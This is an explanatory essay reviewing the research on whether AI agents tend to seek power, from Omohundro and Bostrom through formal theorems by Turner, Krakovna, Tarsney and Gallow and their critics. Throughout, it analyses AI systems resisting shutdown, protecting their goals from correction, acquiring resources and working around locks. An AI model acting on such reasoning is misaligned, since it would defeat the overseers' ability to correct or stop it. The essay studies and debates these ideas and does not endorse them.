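$$-\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\text{continuation}\,|\,\text{program so far}) < \eta$$

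Here $\hat{\pi}$ is the probability a language model assigns to the continuation, and $\eta$ is a threshold the researchers choose. With $\eta = 4$, the assistant learns to complete a passage only while the model assigns it a probability above 1 in 16. The researchers reason that typing predictable text gives the programmer little influence over the finished program, so the assistant should do it for her.

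In tests where another language model played the programmer, the assistant nearly tripled the success rate on hard problems, on average, compared with assistants that had ordinary training on the same programs. Ellis and colleagues then had 18 people try it alongside an untrained model limited to short suggestions. Fourteen said they would enjoy using the assistant more. The participants accepted about 8 per cent of its suggestions, compared with about 6 per cent of the other model's, and it interrupted them less often.

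This is encouraging, but it's far from maximising human freedom. The method estimates how predictable a programmer's next words are and uses that as a rough upper limit on how much they matter, without ever calculating what she could do. A language model also wrote the programs in the training data, and all the tests used competition problems. The researchers warn that someone could train an assistant to empower itself, which they say "would create a general power-seeking agent".

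### One person's options and another's

Maximising one person's options can leave someone else with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put three agents in a small grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each kept walking to goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached. An assistant learned to maximise the user's control over the next three steps. The researchers also trained assistants that tried to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less control than with an assistant that acted at random.

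| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

One assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because letting it out would not have helped the user. No one had instructed either assistant to hinder the bystander.

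The researchers counted any drop in the bystander's control as harm, so an assistant that affected bystanders at random would harm them in about half the layouts. The rates for empowerment don't show that assistants maximising it usually harm bystanders, and the two most capable assistants did so in less than a third of layouts. The more powerful assistants were also much less harmful when they maximised empowerment than when they inferred goals. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, which gave the assistant less reason to interfere.

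One obvious remedy is to count everybody's options. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, then tested it in 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander. The bystander had more control in 52 per cent of them and saw no significant change in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, and the researchers knew of no correct way to decide how much weight to give each person.

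This problem gets much harder for humanity as a whole. If a machine adds up everyone's bits, it will prefer a world in which one person has 21 bits and another has none to a world in which each has ten. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* describes an extreme case, a simulated flock in which 99 agents all tried to maximise the options of a single leader. They lined up with each other so that the leader could go the opposite way, and gave up their own freedom of direction. Treating humanity as one agent would not help, because humanity could still have a vast range of possible futures even if a dictator chose among them.

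Even a machine that looked after only one person could be a nuisance or a danger. A machine that maximised the commuter's options would have a reason to stop her from buying her piano. It might also keep her from climbing mountains, because she would lose all her options if she died. The same kind of machine might give a would-be murderer the weapon he asked for, which Asimov's robots would not be allowed to do.

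A machine whose goal was to give people more options would no longer want options for itself as a final goal. It might still gather them as a means, because with more money and computing power it could do more to expand people's options.

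## Why would a machine with some other goal keep its options open?

Money and computing power would help a machine with almost any job, not just giving people more options. Omohundro based a 2008 argument about AI in general on this observation, and researchers have since proved versions of it for simple mathematical models.

### The chess robot's reasons

Omohundro asks what a system with a goal would do once it was powerful enough to change itself and its surroundings. His argument applies whether the system runs on neural networks, a theorem prover or something else.

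His robot wants only to play chess. Making its software more efficient would help it play better for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. But a careless change could alter its goal. If an upgrade left it wanting to play draughts instead, it would play no more chess, which would be a disaster by its current goal. It therefore has reason to study itself closely before changing anything, and to protect its goal. It also has reason to copy itself onto other machines and to gather space, time, matter and energy, since having more of these helps with almost any goal.

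Omohundro expected barriers to fail against a capable enough system. If the robot's makers locked it out of its own code, it would treat the lock as a problem to solve and might, for example, build a second program to do the forbidden calculations.

Omohundro's talk also makes the more doubtful claim that self-improving systems will come to behave like the perfectly consistent agents of economic theory. He imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could travel in circles forever, paying for every ticket. Omohundro argues that a system that inspected itself would want to remove such flaws. But Bostrom points out that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little by keeping them, and saves itself some effort, if it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker who could exploit them. The robot can have a reason to stay switched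 on without being perfectly consistent, because it only has to want to play chess and foresee that it can't play while it is switched off.

### Sea squirts, paperclips and tax returns

Bostrom's 2012 paper generalized the idea. An instrumental goal is convergent if reaching it would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping its current final goals, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and acquiring resources.

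He also gives exceptions to nearly all of them. A program that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as some copy still has the same goal. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs. More resources may not be worth acquiring if an agent lacks the technology to use them, or if rivals of similar strength have already taken them.

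But a machine with a modest goal may still seek a lot of resources. Suppose its goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, then check again. Each check adds less confidence than the last, but if using resources has no downside for the machine and it has no better use for them, it has a reason to keep checking forever.

Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Many people fill in tax returns every year, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. They do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want.

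The tax return example also shows why neither argument needs the identity claim. People would stop filling in the form as soon as the government abolished the tax, and the chess robot would just as readily give up any option that didn't help it play chess.

However, "a wide range" is vague. A critic could accept all of Bostrom's examples and still think he had picked goals that suited his argument. To answer this, someone would have to define the full range of goals and count how many favour keeping options open.

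### A world made of states

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) attempted such a count in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, using a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent making one choice after another.

The agent's situation is like a board game. The squares are the states it can be in, and the legal moves are its actions. A move's result may be fixed or random, but the possible results and their odds depend only on the current square and the move. A reward function gives each square a number of points, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. A policy specifies which move the agent makes on each square.

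The discount rate, $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. The agent multiplies a reward one step away by $\gamma$, a reward two steps away by $\gamma^2$, and so on. A reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts for about 0.35 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 0.90 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

For a reward function $R$, the value of a state $s$ is the most that an agent starting there can expect to collect:

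$$V^*_R(s,\gamma) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_0)+\gamma R(s_1)+\gamma^2 R(s_2)+\cdots\big],\qquad s_0=s$$

The maximum is over all policies $\pi$, and a policy that achieves it is optimal. Turner and colleagues then define power by averaging over many reward functions:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in state $s$ and can't change that. The total would grow without limit as the agent became more patient, so the fraction in front turns it into a reward per step. A state therefore gives an agent a lot of power if the agent could do well from there for most goals it might have.

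### Two doors

An agent stands in a hall with two doors. The left door opens into room A. The right door opens onto a landing, from which the agent can enter room B, C or D. Once the agent enters any of these four rooms, it can never leave, and it collects that room's reward at every step.

Suppose we know nothing about what the agent wants, so we give each room an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A very patient agent cares only about where it ends up, so it heads for the room with the highest reward. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to be that room, and three of them are behind the right-hand door, so that door is the better choice with probability 3/4.

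The agent also does better on average behind the right door. Room A's reward averages 1/2, while the best of three random rewards averages 3/4. By the definition above, the power of room A is 1/2 and the power of the landing is 3/4.

Impatience weakens the preference. The agent spends one step on the landing before it reaches B, C or D, and an impatient agent cares about what it gets there. If the landing also has a random reward between 0 and 1, the chance that the right door is better works out at

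$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\gamma}{4}$$

| Discount rate, $\gamma$ | Chance that the right door is better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% |
| 0.99 | 74.75% |

An agent that cares only about the next step has no reason to prefer either door, since it compares one random reward with another.

All of these figures describe an agent whose goal we don't know. Now suppose we know that room A has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0. The agent will go left every time, and would do so even if there were a million rooms behind the right door, because none of them would give it any reward.

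### Swapping the rewards

A counting argument gives the same 3/4 for any four different rewards, so the result doesn't depend on a convenient choice of random numbers. The argument starts with a patient agent whose reward function favours room A. We then swap A's reward with that of each other room in turn.

| Reward function | A | B | C | D | Better door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 | Left |
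| A and B swapped | 6 | 9 | 4 | 1 | Right |
| A and C swapped | 4 | 6 | 9 | 1 | Right |
| A and D swapped | 1 | 6 | 4 | 9 | Right |

Swapping the 9 with each of the other three numbers in turn converts a reward function that favours the left door into three that favour the right. No two left-favouring functions produce the same right-favouring one, because anyone who sees where the 9 has gone can undo the swap and recover the original. Of the 24 ways to distribute these four numbers among the rooms, 6 favour the left door and 18 favour the right.

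Turner and colleagues used this kind of swap to prove a general theorem. Roughly, if the places an agent can end up after one choice include a copy of the places it can end up after another, then at least as many reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Their proof uses one swap, so it doesn't rule out a tie. Guaranteeing a majority of three to one takes several swaps, as in the table.

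The theorem isn't true merely by definition, since the best move doesn't always lead to the state with the most power. Turner and colleagues prove this with a small example, which we can picture as a traveller choosing where to settle. The north road leads to the village of Ash, where she can settle or go on to a crossroads that leads to the villages of Birch and Cedar. The east road goes straight to the crossroads. From Ash she can still choose among three villages, so Ash's power is 3/4 if she is very patient, compared with 2/3 for the crossroads. But she should take the north road only if she likes Ash best, which is true one time in three. Otherwise, going through Ash delays her arrival at the village she prefers.

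Power also differs from empowerment, although both measure options. A canteen might serve two lunches and two dinners. Under one plan, customers can combine them freely, and under another, each lunch comes with its own fixed dinner. Either way, a customer can bring about one of two lunches and one of two dinners, so her empowerment is one bit at lunchtime and one bit at dinnertime. If her tastes are random in the same way as the rewards of the rooms, however, her two meals are worth an average total of 1.33 under the free plan and 1.23 under the fixed one. Turner and colleagues' measure of power reflects this difference because it depends on how well she could satisfy her tastes.

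### Why shutdown looks like room A

Researchers usually represent shutdown as a terminal state, which an agent can't leave. An agent that has been switched off is therefore in the same position as one in room A. An agent that stays on may be able to choose among a great many other places to end up.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player around a maze. They keep the game's rules but replace the usual score with many possible reward functions. A player caught by a ghost ends up in a single "game over" state, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Under most reward functions, a very patient player therefore does best by avoiding the ghosts. If there were 1,000 other final states and the rewards were random, as in the rooms, being caught would be the best outcome for one reward function in 1,001.

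The argument applies more strongly to shutdown than to other single states, because a robot that is shut down can't go on to another state. The argument implies that a patient robot probably won't stay forever in the exact centre of a room, but the robot may still pass through the centre on its way somewhere else.

Treating shutdown as one state is a simplification, because the world goes on after a robot is switched off. A robot that wants a garden to flourish may care a lot about what happens next. If a better gardener is ready to take over, the robot could have a good reason to accept shutdown. But once switched off, it could not intervene if the gardener turned out to be lazy, and for most goals the ability to intervene is worth something.

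### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about optimal policies, so it can count outcomes that a real agent would never find a way to reach. For example, some policy would lead a person to buy the winning lottery ticket, so an optimal agent counts as having the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that can go left or right. It can reach two final states on the left and three on the right, but two of the three on the right each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. The agent will never find those actions by trial and error. An optimal agent would have more power on the right, but this agent has more control on the left because it can reach two final states there in practice and only one on the right.

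The agent must also know how its world works and see all of it, and the world must have a finite number of states. The strongest results, including the one about shutdown, apply to agents so patient that only their average reward in the long run matters.

Most importantly, the theorem gives equal weight to every rearrangement of a reward function. As Turner and colleagues acknowledge, engineers try to choose one that produces good behaviour, and we can't infer from the count how often they will succeed. The researchers also say their results don't prove that a superintelligent machine would seek power.

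Even so, the theorem helps to answer the critic's objection that Bostrom cherry-picked his examples. In worlds with the right structure, at least as many goals favour more options as favour fewer, and often far more do.

### Agents that aren't optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the counting argument requires only a "retargetable" decision procedure, meaning one with settings that can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. The procedure doesn't have to be optimal, which matters because no real system follows an optimal policy in a complicated world.

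In the simplest example, Pac-Man can die, get a cherry or get an apple, and he picks the outcome with the highest value. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Death has the highest value in two of them, and one of the fruits does in the other four. Survival can also be the more common result when Pac-Man isn't maximising anything. Suppose he has no goal and is controlled by a dial with six positions, running into the ghost only when the dial is at 1. He then survives at five of the six positions.

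The general theorem is a stricter version of the swap. It applies if every setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes can be changed into $n$ different settings that lead to the larger set, with no two original settings producing the same new one. At least $n$ times as many settings then lead to the larger set. The theorem doesn't apply to a Pac-Man who runs into the ghost whatever his settings, because he isn't retargetable.

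The dial shows that the theorem requires very little, but also that we can learn little from it about a particular machine. For example, Pac-Man always dies if the programmer always leaves the dial at 1.

The argument also depends on what the settings attach values to. Turner and Tadepalli use the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player begins on a platform and can go left, right, up or down, or jump. Suppose the player will die unless it goes down the ladder at once. If the settings attach values to final outcomes, most of them favour going down, because a dead player can't reach many outcomes. But if they attach values to the first action, four out of five favour some other action, and the player dies. The argument therefore applies to agents that care about results. If an agent cares only about which button it presses, most settings can favour an action that closes off its options.

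A learning program's skill affects whether it is retargetable at all. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, can't train a player to leave the first room of the game, so the player would stay there whatever the rewards for items elsewhere. A better explorer could find a sword a few rooms away, and a programmer could send it there by making the reward for the sword large enough. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be easier to retarget. This seems plausible, because people want general-purpose systems they can direct to many tasks. If so, developers can't easily avoid the theorem's main condition without making their systems less useful.

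### Goals that training leaves open

Training selects among goals, and it might select against those that make an agent resist shutdown. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) examines when it would fail to do so.

The argument starts with all the goals that would make an agent behave exactly as it did in training, and there may be many of them. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. The agent could have been trying to reach either the coin or the end of the level, and its behaviour fitted both goals equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

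Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or continue. They assume that the agent never encountered this situation, the shutdown state, or any other state it can now reach during training. The rewards its goal assigns to these states therefore had no effect on its behaviour in training. Swapping these rewards between states produces another goal that fits the training equally well, so the counting argument works again.

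This time, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. If it continues, it may find a state that it can return to again and again. Let $n$ be the number of such states that a sufficiently patient agent would visit often enough to count, in total, for more than a single visit. Then the share of goals that lead the agent to avoid shutdown is at least

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

This guarantees only half of the goals with one such state, but 99 per cent with 99. The true share can be much higher. Suppose there is one such state, the agent can stay in it from the next step onward, and $\gamma = 0.99$. After discounting, staying there is worth 100 times the reward for a single visit, so shutdown is better only if its reward is more than 100 times that state's reward. If both rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, that happens one time in 200.

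The proof requires that no reward is negative. Without this condition, an agent that expected only negative rewards from continuing would do well to shut down, however many states it could visit. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal in training, and that this goal is drawn at random from all those consistent with the training.

The proof assumes that training does not cover shutdown, which may be the easiest assumption to change. If developers shut the agent down many times in training and reward it for cooperating, they can rule out many goals that would make it resist in similar situations. The proof would then no longer apply as it stands, though the agent might still resist in a sufficiently unfamiliar situation. It is also unclear whether training gives real systems stable goals of this kind.

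### Random goals without rewards

These theorems all count settings or reward functions, and those about shutdown assume that an agent collects rewards step by step. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, wanted a result that assumed less about what agents value. He was partly responding to Gallow and another philosopher, David Thorstad, who doubt that instrumental convergence gives much reason to fear catastrophe.

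Tarsney defines power using decision trees. A tree starts at one point and branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs, until every path ends in a final outcome. Once the agent has decided what it would do at each choice, each outcome has a probability. Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

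He gives each outcome a random value to represent ignorance about the agent's goal. Any assignment of values must be as likely as the same values shuffled among the outcomes. No range of possible values can be ruled out in advance, and the chance that the agent values every outcome equally must be zero. The agent then picks the option with the highest value on average, choosing at random if there is a tie.

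Suppose one branch lets the agent choose outcome A or B, while another lets it choose A, B or C. If no two outcomes have the same value, the agent likes C best a third of the time, and then it takes the second branch. When it likes A or B best, the branches are equally good and it picks one at random. Overall, it takes the second branch two times in three.

In some cases, this preference is certain. Suppose a weak position gives each of the three outcomes a probability of 1/3, and a strong position lets the agent shift ten percentage points from any outcome to any other. An agent that values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0 gets an expected value of 0.5 from the weak position and can get 0.6 from the strong one. Any other agent that isn't indifferent among the outcomes would also gain, so a randomly drawn agent will choose the strong position with probability 1.

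Tarsney also proves weaker results for positions that offer different outcomes, as the two doors did. He allows the outcomes to swap places before comparing the lotteries.

| The stronger position offers | A randomly drawn agent |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the weaker one offers, and more | is more likely than not to choose it |
| Every lottery the weaker one offers, with room to shift probability in any direction | will choose it with probability 1 |
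| Every lottery the weaker one offers after outcomes swap places, and more | is at least as likely to choose it as the weaker one |
| The same after a swap, with room to shift probability in any direction | is more likely than not to choose it |

The third result can't be made stronger, because extra lotteries are sometimes useless. In one of Tarsney's examples, the weaker position gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The stronger position offers a choice of two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Outcome 3 has the same probability in all three lotteries, so the choice depends only on whether the agent prefers outcome 1 or outcome 2. It takes the weaker position if it prefers outcome 1 and the stronger position if it prefers outcome 2. Both preferences are equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't make the agent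 any more likely to choose the stronger position.

Survival fits this framework without any need to count states. A destroyed agent can do nothing more, so it faces a single lottery. If it survives, it can normally get nearly the same lottery by doing nothing, and others by acting. Free information is similar, because an agent that learns something can always ignore it and act as it would have anyway. Money, energy and computing power fit less neatly, because the assumption that they help with every possible goal is an idealisation.

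Tarsney's results are modest, and he proves that no ranking of this kind can compare every pair of situations. But his results apply even when gaining power has a downside. Suppose an agent can expect a value of 0.6 from a weak position and 0.7 from a strong one, but trying to reach the strong one could lead to an outcome worth nothing. It should still try if the chance of that outcome is below one in seven.

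## Do these arguments predict that machines would try to take control from people?

Tarsney's theorems imply that a machine with an unknown goal has some reason to prefer a stronger position. Most people would also like a stronger position, but very few try to take over a country. So anyone who predicts that machines would take control from people also has to show that machines would go that far to strengthen their position. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the best-known arguments fail to show this.

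### From a salary to a bank robbery

Thorstad separates three claims, which we can call usefulness, pursuit and catastrophe. The usefulness claim is that things like money and power would help agents achieve many different goals. The pursuit claim is that many kinds of intelligent agents will probably try to get them. The catastrophe claim is that these agents will probably pursue these things so far that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently and disastrously lose control of its future.

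Bostrom defines convergent instrumental goals as those that are useful for a wide range of final goals, and concludes in the same sentence that many agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad thinks this inference is too quick. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He does pursue money to some degree, since he hopes to be paid every month. But that is very different from robbing a bank, and even more different from trying to rule the world, which he says most people would find rather unappealing.

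Even someone without scruples may also forgo useful money or power if getting it would mean giving up something they value more. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that a billion dollars might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a nation-state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

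These examples show that usefulness doesn't imply catastrophe. But they all involve agents who already care about other people or have something better to do, and we can't assume that either is true of a machine.

### Sheep in Dreamland

Among the mathematical arguments, Thorstad mainly criticizes Turner and colleagues' theorem about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. In a passage he quotes, Turner and colleagues also conjecture that very patient agents will tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". If this is true, the argument would come much closer to implying catastrophe.

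Thorstad replies that the theorem doesn't support the conjecture. A machine that wanted to save the whales would seek power in the theorem's sense, but nobody would have to lose anything. He also thinks avoiding shutdown belongs at a later stage of the argument, because it would explain why people couldn't easily stop a machine that was already trying to take over, but not why the machine would try.

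This second point seems too strong. People can switch the machine off, so if it wants to stay on for some harmless reason, it has a possible conflict with them from the start. It might deal with the conflict by taking control of everyone who could reach the switch, but it might also copy itself elsewhere or be so useful that nobody wants to turn it off. We can't tell from the theorem which of these it would choose, and Turner and colleagues' conjecture depends on it choosing something like the first.

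Thorstad's next objection uses a place he calls Dreamland. Suppose we add a third door to the hall with four rooms from the previous section. It leads to a dormitory with 96 beds. The agent can move between beds but can never leave, and it can only count sheep there. If every room and every bed has an independent random reward, the highest reward will be in the dormitory 96% of the time. A very patient agent will therefore nearly always enter the dormitory and count sheep forever.

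If a defender of the theorem accepts this result, the danger becomes easy to remove, because engineers would only have to tell their machines about Dreamland. The defender could instead say that a clever machine would value the beds about equally because they are all much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but a defender who gives it must abandon the idea that we can predict what a machine will do by counting states. If 96 beds should count as roughly one outcome, it is hard to see why the many states outside shutdown should each count separately.

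The objection works against anyone who infers the probability of resisting shutdown from the number of states, but not against Tarsney's argument for survival, which doesn't rely on counting states.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an agent by rearranging its values. He imagines that he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to arrange these numbers, and 18 of them make some crime the best choice. But his upbringing and his ability to learn made some arrangements far more likely than others, so it doesn't follow that he had a three in four chance of becoming a criminal.

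This is a good objection to treating all arrangements as equally likely. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer it with a theorem that counts only the goals that fit an agent's training, but they still assume that those goals are equally likely. Thorstad could reply that a machine that learned to care about people in training would probably still care about them to some extent in new situations.

### Pizza and Othello

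Turner and colleagues' conjecture also depends on whether one agent can gain power without taking it from another. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that if any one of them suggested different toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend therefore has complete power over the pizza without reducing the others' power.

In the board game Othello, players may place a disc only where it traps and flips at least one of the opponent's discs. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard describes an Othello program that learned to limit its opponent's choices. This is a good strategy because a player with few moves can often be forced into a bad one. A program whose only goal is to win has a reason to do this, even if it has no drive to dominate anyone.

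The Othello program supports the conjecture in a world where one side's win is the other's loss, but it is much weaker evidence about a world where people and machines can trade, divide up tasks or ignore each other. Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. For example, a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi and a family that wants to heat its house may both need the same electricity, but they have no such conflict over what the family reads in the evening.

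So the conjecture is plausible when resources are scarce and the machine's goal has no natural stopping point. Even then, "to the detriment of" other agents could mean anything from raising their electricity bills to causing their extinction.

### What would a machine with random desires do?

Gallow takes a different approach. He grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires would be random, and asks what it would then be likely to do. He calls the agent Sia and gives every complete way the world could go, $W$, a random number $D(W)$ that says how much she would like it. The numbers all have the same average, are as likely to be above it as below it by any given amount, and tell us nothing about each other. Sia then picks the act $A$ with the highest expected value:

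$$\text{value of } A = \sum_W D(W)\,P_A(W)$$

Here $P_A(W)$ is the probability that the world will go that way if she does $A$.

A complete description of the world includes what Sia does. If she loves calculating digits of pi, she might hate to interrupt the calculation to take over the world, even if she could calculate faster afterwards. Gallow thinks we shouldn't rule this out by assumption. He proves that, for any two acts in a single decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. If her only choices were to seize a power station or plant a tree, there would be a 50 per cent chance that she would seize the power station.

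With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others. Gallow shows that if the random numbers follow the same bell curve, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. He measures this by

$$\lVert P_A\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

which is 1 for an act with a certain result and about 0.71 for one that depends on a fair coin. If two acts have certain results and a third depends on a coin, Sia chooses each of the certain ones about 35 per cent of the time and the coin about 30 per cent. If the third act instead had an enormous number of equally likely results, its share would fall toward 25 per cent, which Gallow proves is the lowest possible for any of three acts.

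It is unclear whether this makes a takeover more likely. A world without people might be more predictable, but the result of trying to get rid of them would depend on how they fought back, which could be very hard to predict. Sia might also leave more to chance by making herself more intelligent, since she can't easily know what she would choose afterwards.

### Take or wait

Gallow's main example about options is a game in which Sia, whose desires are random, is offered a different prize each day. She can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are five prizes and she knows what they are, the first is her favourite only one time in five, so she waits on the first day 80 per cent of the time. Gallow therefore accepts that an agent with random desires tends to favour choices that lead to more choices. Turner and colleagues found something similar by counting reward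 functions.

But he denies that this is a bias toward survival. In his next case, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so she is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

We can calculate how much more likely she is to play in a smaller version of the game, where she plays only once and, if she survives, chooses between two prizes. If her values for death, the safe option and the two prizes are all drawn at random from the same bell curve, she will pull the trigger about 65 per cent of the time. This is partly because her desires are random, so death is on average no worse for her than any other outcome.

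The case shows that keeping more choices for later can mean risking death. However, it depends on the safe option leaving Sia with nothing further to decide. Normally, a person who declines to play Russian roulette still has choices to make tomorrow, and so would a machine that stayed switched on. If the safe option also led to the two prizes, Sia would have much less reason to play.

Using Gallow's 50 per cent result against the claim that machines would gather resources has a similar problem. Suppose Sia has ten possible plans whose outcomes are all certain, and nine of them begin by gathering resources. Given any two plans, she is equally likely to prefer either one, as Gallow's result requires. But there is still a nine in ten chance that her favourite plan begins with gathering resources. When a critic raised a case of this kind online, Gallow replied that it matters whether Sia picks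 a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, or makes a series of separate choices. He was "not at all confident" what she would do in the critic's example.

The disagreement is therefore largely about which decisions a powerful machine would actually face. If most of the plans open to it begin by gathering resources, random desires will usually lead it to gather them. Gallow doesn't assume that most plans begin this way, and he knows of no natural way to say how likely each kind of decision is. Some plans clearly don't begin this way. If Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would delay the milk.

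He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either. In the same way, Sia could be unlikely to exterminate humanity even if she is more likely to do that than to take up gardening. He adds that a future without people might offer her fewer choices, because other agents tend to give us decisions to make.

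His results seem to conflict with Tarsney's, but the two philosophers describe different agents. In his argument for survival, Tarsney treats being destroyed as roughly equivalent to surviving and doing nothing. Sia might care about the difference and might prefer to be destroyed. Engineers usually build machines to get results, so machines seem more likely to care mainly about results. If so, Tarsney's model is more useful, though nobody has shown that real machines will care only about results.

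### Can a machine let go of its goal?

Gallow finds it fairly plausible that Sia will often act to keep her present desires, which is one item on Bostrom's list. Suppose she can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will certainly lead her to take the first prize. There are three possible results: she keeps her desires and gets the first prize, keeps them and gets the second, or changes them and gets the first. If each result is equally likely to be the one she now likes best, she will keep her desires two times in three.

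People may need to correct a machine's goal after they have switched it on, and a machine that wants to keep its goal has a reason to stop them.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that a rational agent need not try to keep its goals. Suppose that Omohundro's chess robot gives up its goal of playing chess. It can be rationally required to take the means to that goal only while it still has the goal. So, they argue, there is no time at which it has the goal and fails to do something the goal requires.

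Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, which is choosing suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The robot might have a good reason to keep caring about chess, but that reason would have to come from ends-rationality. They argue that an agent makes no mistake about means when it drops a goal, though they don't deny that keeping the goal usually makes the agent more likely to achieve it.

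The obvious reply is that the robot has to decide to give up chess while it still wants to play and can foresee the consequences. If its goal is about how much chess it plays over its whole existence, giving up chess would serve that goal very badly.

No journal appears to have published a reply to the paper, but the argument has had critics online. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion suspected that the dispute was only about words, and was worried about machines that care about something the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Gandhi would presumably refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he wouldn't want the killings to happen, even if he would no longer mind them after taking it.

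This reply seems right for machines that care about the future in that way. Southan and colleagues' argument is stronger against the claim that rationality alone would make every machine protect its goals. A machine that cared only about its present move could let someone change its goal for the next one without acting against its current goal. Engineers might therefore find such machines easier to correct but less useful for long projects.

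The argument does not apply to the rest of Bostrom's list. A machine that didn't mind losing its goal next year could still gather money and computing power to pursue that goal today.

### Two diners

Tarsney found a limit to his own argument. Unless we know something about a machine's goal, we can't always rank two positions by how much power they give it in a way that predicts which one it would choose.

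Imagine a restaurant that serves one of ten dishes chosen at random. One diner is easy to please and dislikes only the oysters. Another is hard to please and likes only the duck. Each diner can have either a veto, which removes one dish from the draw, or a boost, which makes one dish three times as likely as each of the others. A dish the diner likes is worth 1, and any other dish is worth 0.

| Position | Easy to please | Hard to please |
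|---|---|---|
| No influence over the draw | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Veto one dish | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Boost one dish | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Get any chosen dish 99 per cent of the time | 0.999 | 0.99 |

The easy diner prefers the veto and the hard diner prefers the boost, so if we know nothing about the guest, we can't say which power they will want. Tarsney uses a version of this choice to prove that no ranking of all positions by power can reliably predict, for every pair of positions, which one an agent with an unknown goal is more likely to choose. This is a serious limit because most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

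The last row of the table shows why Tarsney thinks the prediction becomes more definite for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent wants, no other position would serve it better. With 99 per cent control, the easy diner does very slightly worse than with the veto, but the hard diner does nearly four times as well as with the boost.

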